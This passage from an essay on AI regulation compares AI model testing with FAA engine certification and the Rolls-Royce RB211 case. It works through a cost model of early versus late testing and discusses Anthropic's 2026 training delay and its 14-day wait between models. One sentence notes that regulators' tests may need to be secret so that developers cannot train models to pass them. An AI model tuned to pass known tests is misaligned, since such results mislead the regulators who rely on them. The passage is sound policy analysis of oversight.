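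This is a much stronger argument against writing a particular test into a statute than against requiring tests. The law requires the FAA to set safety standards, but the agency, not Congress, decides details such as the weight of the birds used in engine tests. It can also add special conditions when a design like the GE90's composite fan does not fit its standards. An AI regulator could work the same way if it could revise its tests within months. It might also have to keep some tests secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Engine tests don't need to be secret, because knowing the bird's weight in advance only helps manufacturers build a stronger blade.

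### What is already at stake when the result arrives

Rolls-Royce had sold its fan before it knew the answer. Whether a developer tests early depends partly on what it would lose by finding a fault late, and this can be put as a simple sum. Let *q* be the chance that the product has a serious fault, *E* the cost of fixing it early, *F* the cost of fixing it late, delays included, and *c* the extra cost of testing early. If the developer will have to fix the fault either way, early testing pays when

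*c* < *q* × (*F* − *E*)

Suppose that *q* is 20 per cent, *E* is $2 million, *F* is $30 million and *c* is $1 million. Early testing then costs $1 million and saves $5.6 million on average. But suppose that nobody can block the release, and that releasing the product with its fault would cost the company only $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The company would release it rather than spend $30 million on a late repair. Early testing would then save 20 per cent of $3 million, or $600,000, which is less than it costs. These numbers are invented, and plenty of people at AI companies care about more than money. But the example shows that a regulator who can block a release also gives developers a financial reason to test sooner.

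The threat of refusal does not always make a company test early. Rolls-Royce knew that the authorities could refuse the RB211 and still tested late, probably in part because it underestimated the chance of a serious fault in the blades. An AI company that is short of cash or afraid of a rival could make the same choice even under the strictest law.

A further difficulty for AI developers is that many tests need the finished model. By then the company has paid for the training, and it may have committed to data centres and told investors what to expect. It can reduce this problem by testing smaller models first and by testing the large one at intervals during training, but neither will reliably reveal abilities that appear only late in training.

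AI companies have a better fallback than Rolls-Royce, whose switch to titanium blades required a redesign. An AI company can usually keep selling its previous model, which already works and is familiar to customers. It also rarely has a contract like Lockheed's, with penalties for failing to deliver a particular model by a particular date. A failed test therefore mainly causes delay, which is expensive if a competitor releases something better in the meantime.

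Anthropic's decisions in November 2026 suggest that a company under this pressure can still slow down. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had just listed its shares, and that the price had briefly fallen below the offer price. The company nevertheless delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and moved people to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

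Anthropic was less strict with itself on another point. Amodei recommends a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model to help build the next one, but Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. The three Fable releases of 2026 were 84 and 69 days apart. At that pace, the wait he recommends would take up most or all of the time between models, while Anthropic's takes up about a fifth. He says the company may lengthen its 14-day wait. Waiting 90 days while its rivals did not would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, which is a fair argument for a law that binds all developers and a reason not to expect any of them to wait that long on their own.
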